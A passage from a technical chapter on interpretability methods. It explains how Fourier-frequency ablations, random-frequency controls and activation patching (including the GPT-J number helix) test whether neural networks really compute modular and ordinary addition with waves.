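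where the columns of B are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace and μ is the average vector. Subtracting μ first leaves the average in place, so later layers still receive a fairly typical input. The formula removes everything that varies in the plane, including any other frequency that happens to lie there. Projecting along the rows instead removes one frequency from every direction and leaves the others alone.

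### Ablations in modular addition

Nanda and colleagues applied the row method to the logits of their network at p = 113. For each candidate answer, the logits for all 12,769 pairs (a, b) form a square table. They took the DFT of each table along a and b, set some components to zero and transformed back. Then they computed the loss, the average of −ln(probability of the right answer). Spreading the probability evenly over all 113 answers gives a loss of ln 113, or 4.73.

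Removing any one of the five key frequencies raised the loss significantly, while removing any of the other 51 did no harm. Other tests changed the neurons' activity and replaced parts of the network with formulas.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Only the key frequencies kept in the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Logits replaced by five fitted cosines | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 433 neurons replaced by single-frequency formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
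| Neuron activity limited to the ten directions that the output weights read for the key frequencies | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Those ten directions removed | 5.27 |

Without the ten directions, the network does worse than random guessing. The four networks trained from other random starting points behaved the same way. Removing their key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, and removing everything else reduced it to about a quarter of its original value.

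The improvements are real but very small. At a loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, the wrong answers have a combined probability of about one in four million, so the extra components are faint noise. The tests on the logits also don't show whether the attention or neuron layers use the sixth strong frequency in the embedding. Testing that would require removing the frequency from the embedding.

The key frequencies alone aren't always enough to preserve a network's performance. Furuta and colleagues kept only the key frequencies in networks trained at p = 97. For addition, the loss fell from 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ to 5.0 × 10⁻⁸. For subtraction, it rose from 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.71, because the network also relied on several weaker frequencies, which they call "dependent". Removing only the key frequencies would have shown that the subtraction network relies on them, but not that it also relies on the weaker ones.

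### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues turned these ablations into two measures that they could follow through training:

- Restricted loss is the loss after setting everything in the logits to zero except the constant and the twenty products of sines and cosines that make up cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) for the five key frequencies.
- Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing only the key frequencies.

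A low restricted loss means the key frequencies alone are enough for the task. A high excluded loss means the network relies on them even for pairs in its training data. The flat spectrum of a single spike suggests that memorized answers are spread over many frequencies, so removing five should barely affect them.

During the first 1,400 passes, excluded loss fell along with the ordinary training loss while restricted loss stayed high, so the network was fitting its training pairs without the key frequencies. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, although the ordinary losses on training and unseen pairs hardly changed. The network was switching from memorized answers to the key frequencies for pairs it already answered correctly. During training, filtering out the other frequencies improved its accuracy on unseen pairs, so it had a working general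 method before it had removed the memorized answers.

Nanda and colleagues chose the key frequencies from the finished network and then traced them back through training. This guarantees part of the result, since frequencies chosen for being strong at the end must have grown at some point. It also means that nobody could have computed the two measures during training. However, the main finding is that the growth starts thousands of passes before the jump in accuracy, and the choice of frequencies does not determine that timing.

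One can avoid relying on hindsight by computing a separate excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies at every stage of training and taking the largest. Nanda and colleagues report that this version looks broadly similar, but they don't show the plots.

### Comparison with random frequencies

Removing a large part of any network's weights is likely to damage it, so an ablation needs a comparison. *Grokking Can Be Steered* provides one for networks with two hidden layers at p = 31, where there are 15 distinct frequencies. The researchers ranked the frequencies by their power in the first layer's weights, then kept or removed the top k. They repeated this with k frequencies chosen at random, using 20 draws for each of five networks. The table shows the accuracy on unseen pairs for ordinary training.

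| Number of frequencies, k | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the top k | 23% | 57% | 86% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Keep k at random | 10% | 21% | 40% | 58% | 76% | 90% |
| Remove the top k | 83% | 44% | 19% | 6% | 2% | 2% |
| Remove k at random | 94% | 83% | 62% | 44% | 27% | 13% |

Removing eight random frequencies cuts the accuracy to 44%, the same as removing the top four, so a drop of that size doesn't by itself show that the removed frequencies were special. The ranking still matters, because the top frequencies beat the random ones in both tests for every k from 2 to 14, in every network. If anything, the comparison understates the difference, since four random frequencies include on average one of the top four.

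With the modified learning rule, accuracy was 73% after removing the top four frequencies and 87% after removing four random ones. The gap is smaller because that network relies on more frequencies.

Fuentes and colleagues measured how strongly the network at p = 113 distorts small circles, both in the planes of the five key frequencies and in 20 random planes. The key planes scored between 0.302 and 0.435, and the random planes had a median of 0.697. But three of the random planes scored 0.401, 0.430 and 0.431, within the range of the key planes, so a comparison with only one random plane could have missed the difference.

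In large vectors, removing random directions can be too easy a comparison. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* trained transformers to add modulo 113 in two artificial languages with no tokens in common. For each language, the researchers found the eight-dimensional subspace that the model uses for its answers. Removing one language's subspace while the model worked in the other language lowered accuracy by 98.9 percentage points. Removing an answer subspace taken from a separately trained model instead lowered it by 0.1 points.

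The second subspace is a weak comparison, even though it comes from a model that solves the same task, because separately trained models place their answers in unrelated directions. The researchers measured an overlap of 0.216 between these models' subspaces, compared with 0.211 for random subspaces and 0.944 for the two languages within one model. The comparison therefore rules out the explanation that removing any eight dimensions would cause the damage, but not the explanation that the damage comes from removing eight dimensions in which the vectors vary a lot. To test that second explanation, the analyst should remove other directions that hold as much variance.

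### Frequencies that cover for one another

Rangamani removed the six key frequencies from the output weights of the recurrent network at p = 113, first one at a time and then cumulatively.

| Frequency | Accuracy without this one | Accuracy without this one and those above |
|---|---|---|
| 47 | 100% | 100% |
| 29 | 99.9% | 100% |
| 54 | 100% | 87.3% |
| 6 | 99.4% | 28.3% |
| 15 | 100% | 6.2% |
| 20 | 99.8% | 0.9% |

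Removing all six frequencies reduces the network to chance, but removing any one has little effect because the other five compensate. Single removals would therefore wrongly suggest that none of the six matters.

Accuracy also doesn't reflect gradual damage. With one frequency left, the right answer's lead over the best wrong answer would be only 0.0015 on a scale where the top score is 1, even if the cosines were exact. Slight errors in the network's waves can overturn that lead, which probably explains why accuracy falls to 6.2% when only frequency 20 remains. Either the loss or the gap between the right answer's logit and the next highest would show the lead shrinking before any answer changed. Nanda and colleagues measured loss, so they could detect the effect of each key frequency.

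The drops in the table depend on the order of removal, so the largest drop, from removing frequency 6, doesn't show that frequency 6 is the most important. Six frequencies give only 64 possible sets to remove, so one could test them all and average each frequency's effect.

The layer from which a frequency is removed also matters. Each frequency has its own pair of directions in the output weights, but the main directions in earlier layers mix frequencies. Rangamani found that removing the directions associated with one frequency from these earlier layers also weakened others.

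### Patching a helix into a language model

Kantamneni and Tegmark used activation patching to test whether GPT-J adds with the waves they had found in its number vectors. Their method works as follows:

1. Run the model on a problem such as 23 + 45 and store its vector for 23 at a chosen layer.
2. Run the model on a problem with a different first number, such as 61 + 45, and record the logit for 68, the answer to the original problem.
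3. Run the second problem again with the stored vector in place of the vector for 61, and record how much the logit for 68 rises.

They averaged this rise over 100 pairs of problems the model could solve. They tested a description of the vectors by replacing the stored vector in step 3 with the one the description predicts for 23.

The helix predicts the vector for *a* from nine numbers: *a* itself, and the cosine and sine of *a* at periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark reduced the vectors to 100 principal components, fitted these by linear regression on the nine numbers and converted the result back to a full vector. They compared the helix with circles alone, a polynomial of degree nine and the first nine principal components of the real vector. The table gives the score at the best layer for each.

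| Vector inserted | Rise in the logit | Share of the full effect |
|---|---|---|
| Real vector | 8.34 | 100% |
| Helix | 7.21 | 86% |
| Circles only | 6.83 | 82% |
| Nine principal components | 6.13 | 74% |
| Polynomial | 3.09 | 37% |

The helix's lead over the principal components is impressive because the components are measured from the real vector, whereas the helix predicts the vector from the number alone. Only eight of the helix's nine values contribute to that prediction, since the sine of period 2 adds nothing. Still, principal components capture the directions of greatest variance, which need not be the ones that matter for addition.

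The remaining gap is larger than it looks from the 86% score. Logits are logarithms, so a shortfall of 1.13 means that the right answer gets about a third of the weight it would get from the real vector, before the model converts the weights to probabilities. The score also counts only the rise in one answer's logit. A patch that raised every logit equally would score well without changing the output probabilities, so the difference between the new answer's logit and the old one's would be a better measure.

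The circle of period 100 can replace much of the line, so the fit with circles alone already contains information about size. Adding the line to the circles improves the score by only 0.38, but this doesn't show that the model makes little use of size.

### Controls, other tasks and the T = 2 wave

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the helix was flexible enough to fit anything. They fitted it to 80% of the numbers and patched in its predictions for the other 20%. The helix and the circles still outperformed the principal components. When they shuffled the numbers before fitting, the patch had no effect. Eight functions would explain about 8% of the variance of 100 shuffled vectors by chance, which is evidently too little to change the model's answer.

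Removing the helix directions from the vector did about as much damage as removing the whole vector. GPT-J's vectors have 4,096 values, so nine random directions would usually hold very little of the variation. Removing the nine leading principal components would have been the more useful comparison.

The helix did worse on some other tasks.

| Task | Real vector | Helix | Principal components | Polynomial |
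|---|---|---|---|---|
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

The principal components scored higher than the helix on division, multiplication and the equation. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the vectors may contain further structure that addition doesn't need. On division, the polynomial does as well as the helix, which makes sense because rounding down to a multiple of 5 depends mostly on the number's size.

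These experiments also help assess the T = 2 peak, which a single extra input had hidden in GPT-J's spectrum. The regression uses the exact period and the numbers 0 to 99, so the missing peak doesn't affect it. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that fits including T = 2 affect the model's answers and that later neurons often read this wave, so they kept it despite the fragile peak. They were right to do so, but the evidence for T = 2 alone is weaker than the evidence for the whole helix. In Pythia-6.9B, the best fit with three circles used periods 5, 10 and 100, and T = 2 was added only as the fourth. The period-10 circle already determines whether a number is odd or even, so the T = 2 wave may add little.

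Scores on the mod 2 task are weak evidence about parity. A polynomial of degree nine cannot alternate 99 times over the numbers 0 to 99, as parity does, yet it recovers 0.88 of the 0.98 available, so most of that score must come from something other than parity. A more direct test would remove only the T = 2 wave and check whether the model's sums become odd when they should be even.

### Waves that survive removal

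An ablation can fail to remove the wave it targets. Suppose someone tries to remove parity from a table of 361 numbers by deleting the highest bin, 180. The true wave has the same strength everywhere, say 1, but the deleted part has a strength of 1.27·sin(πn/361). What remains at each number is therefore

1 − 1.27·sin(πn/361).

The wave's remaining strength is close to 1 for small numbers, reaches zero near 104, turns negative up to about 257 and then recovers. Only 19% of the wave's power remains across the whole table, but its remaining strength averages 48% over the numbers 0 to 99, so a model could still tell odd from even on two-digit problems. The analyst might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use parity.

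The solution is to fit the wave at its exact period and subtract the fit. For parity, the result is easy to check because the even and odd rows should then have the same average.

Removing slow frequencies deletes too much, because it also removes any smooth trend. This is why Zhou and colleagues could not use their low-frequency filter to distinguish slow waves from a smooth dependence on size. An analyst can separate the two with two runs, one that removes only a line, a quadratic and a cubic, and another that removes only the part of the slow wave that these curves cannot reproduce. If the first removal ruins the answers and the second has no effect, the model needs only a smooth dependence on size.

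However, this test needs a range with several cycles, because a cubic can fit a single cycle so closely that the second removal would take away very little.

### Whether the formula is the model's own

A formula can successfully replace part of a network without describing how the network works. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, a sum of cosines in a + b − c, fitted to the training pairs, explains only 57% of the variance in the ordinary network's logits but gets every unseen pair right. For the network trained with the modified learning rule, the formula explains 42% of the variance and again makes no mistakes, while the network itself is right only about 98% of the time.

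The units-digit lookup from an earlier chapter is a more extreme case. Its vectors exactly equal a sum of waves, so patching in those waves would completely restore the model's behaviour, even though the model would only be looking up digits, not rotating points around circles. Good patching scores show that the waves carry the information the model needs in a form it can read, but not that later layers treat each wave as a separate quantity. A linear probe shows even less, because it tests only whether information can be read out and doesn't change the model's computation.

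One can get closer to the computation by checking an intermediate step. The addition formula predicts which products of waves should appear and how strong they should be. Suppose a quantity inside the network contains the terms

P·cos(wa)·cos(wb) + Q·sin(wa)·sin(wb).

The cos(w(a + b)) term has strength (P − Q)/2, and the cos(w(a − b)) term has strength (P + Q)/2. Addition requires the second term to be zero, so Q = −P. For sin(w(a + b)), the products sin(wa)cos(wb) and cos(wa)sin(wb) must have equal strength.

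In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) applied this check to a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. Their model receives pictures of two letters that stand for numbers from 0 to 22 and draws the letter for the sum modulo 23. Its main frequencies are 1, 3, 7 and 9. The table compares some of its terms with those that Nanda and colleagues found.

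| Network | Frequency | P | Q | Sum part | Difference part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, p = 113 | 14 | 44.6 | −43.6 | 44.1 | 0.5 |
| Transformer, p = 113 | 35 | 40.7 | −43.6 | 42.2 | −1.5 |
| Diffusion model, p = 23 | 1 | 138,910 | −139,849 | 139,380 | −470 |
| Diffusion model, p = 23 | 3 | 171,404 | −181,490 | 176,447 | −5,043 |
| Diffusion model, p = 23 | 2 | 939 | −426 | 683 | 257 |

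At the main frequencies, the difference part is at most a few percent of the sum part. At frequency 2, which the model barely uses, the product terms are tiny and poorly matched. Storing waves for a and b would not by itself explain the matched products at the main frequencies.

These terms are stronger evidence in the inputs to the neurons than in the logits, because the pizza algorithm also produces them in the logits. Kim and colleagues found them in the neurons' inputs, before any nonlinear step there, so the attention layer must have multiplied the waves. The check tests only the form of the calculation, so showing that the output depends on these terms also requires an ablation.

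Nobody has completed this check for GPT-J. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that a helix in a + b describes the vector at the end of the problem well, at some layers better than 27 principal components do. They also fitted a line and waves to the inputs of 4,587 neurons and ran the model with the fitted values, holding all other neurons at their averages. The model kept about 75% of the performance it had when the same neurons received their real inputs. But each neuron's fit has 27 adjustable numbers, and they could not isolate the step that combines the helices for a and b into one for a + b.

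Another approach is to predict a specific new answer instead of a loss of accuracy. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) trained probes on addition in Llama to locate its Fourier features, then applied them to questions about cyclic concepts, which were not in the probes' training data. Moving the features to the position for another number steered the model's answers towards that number. This is good evidence that the model shares these features between tasks, since an accidental fit to addition would be unlikely to transfer. The researchers also enlarged the circles when they moved the features, so the experiment shows that the features can control the answer, but shows less clearly how much the model relies on them at their normal size.
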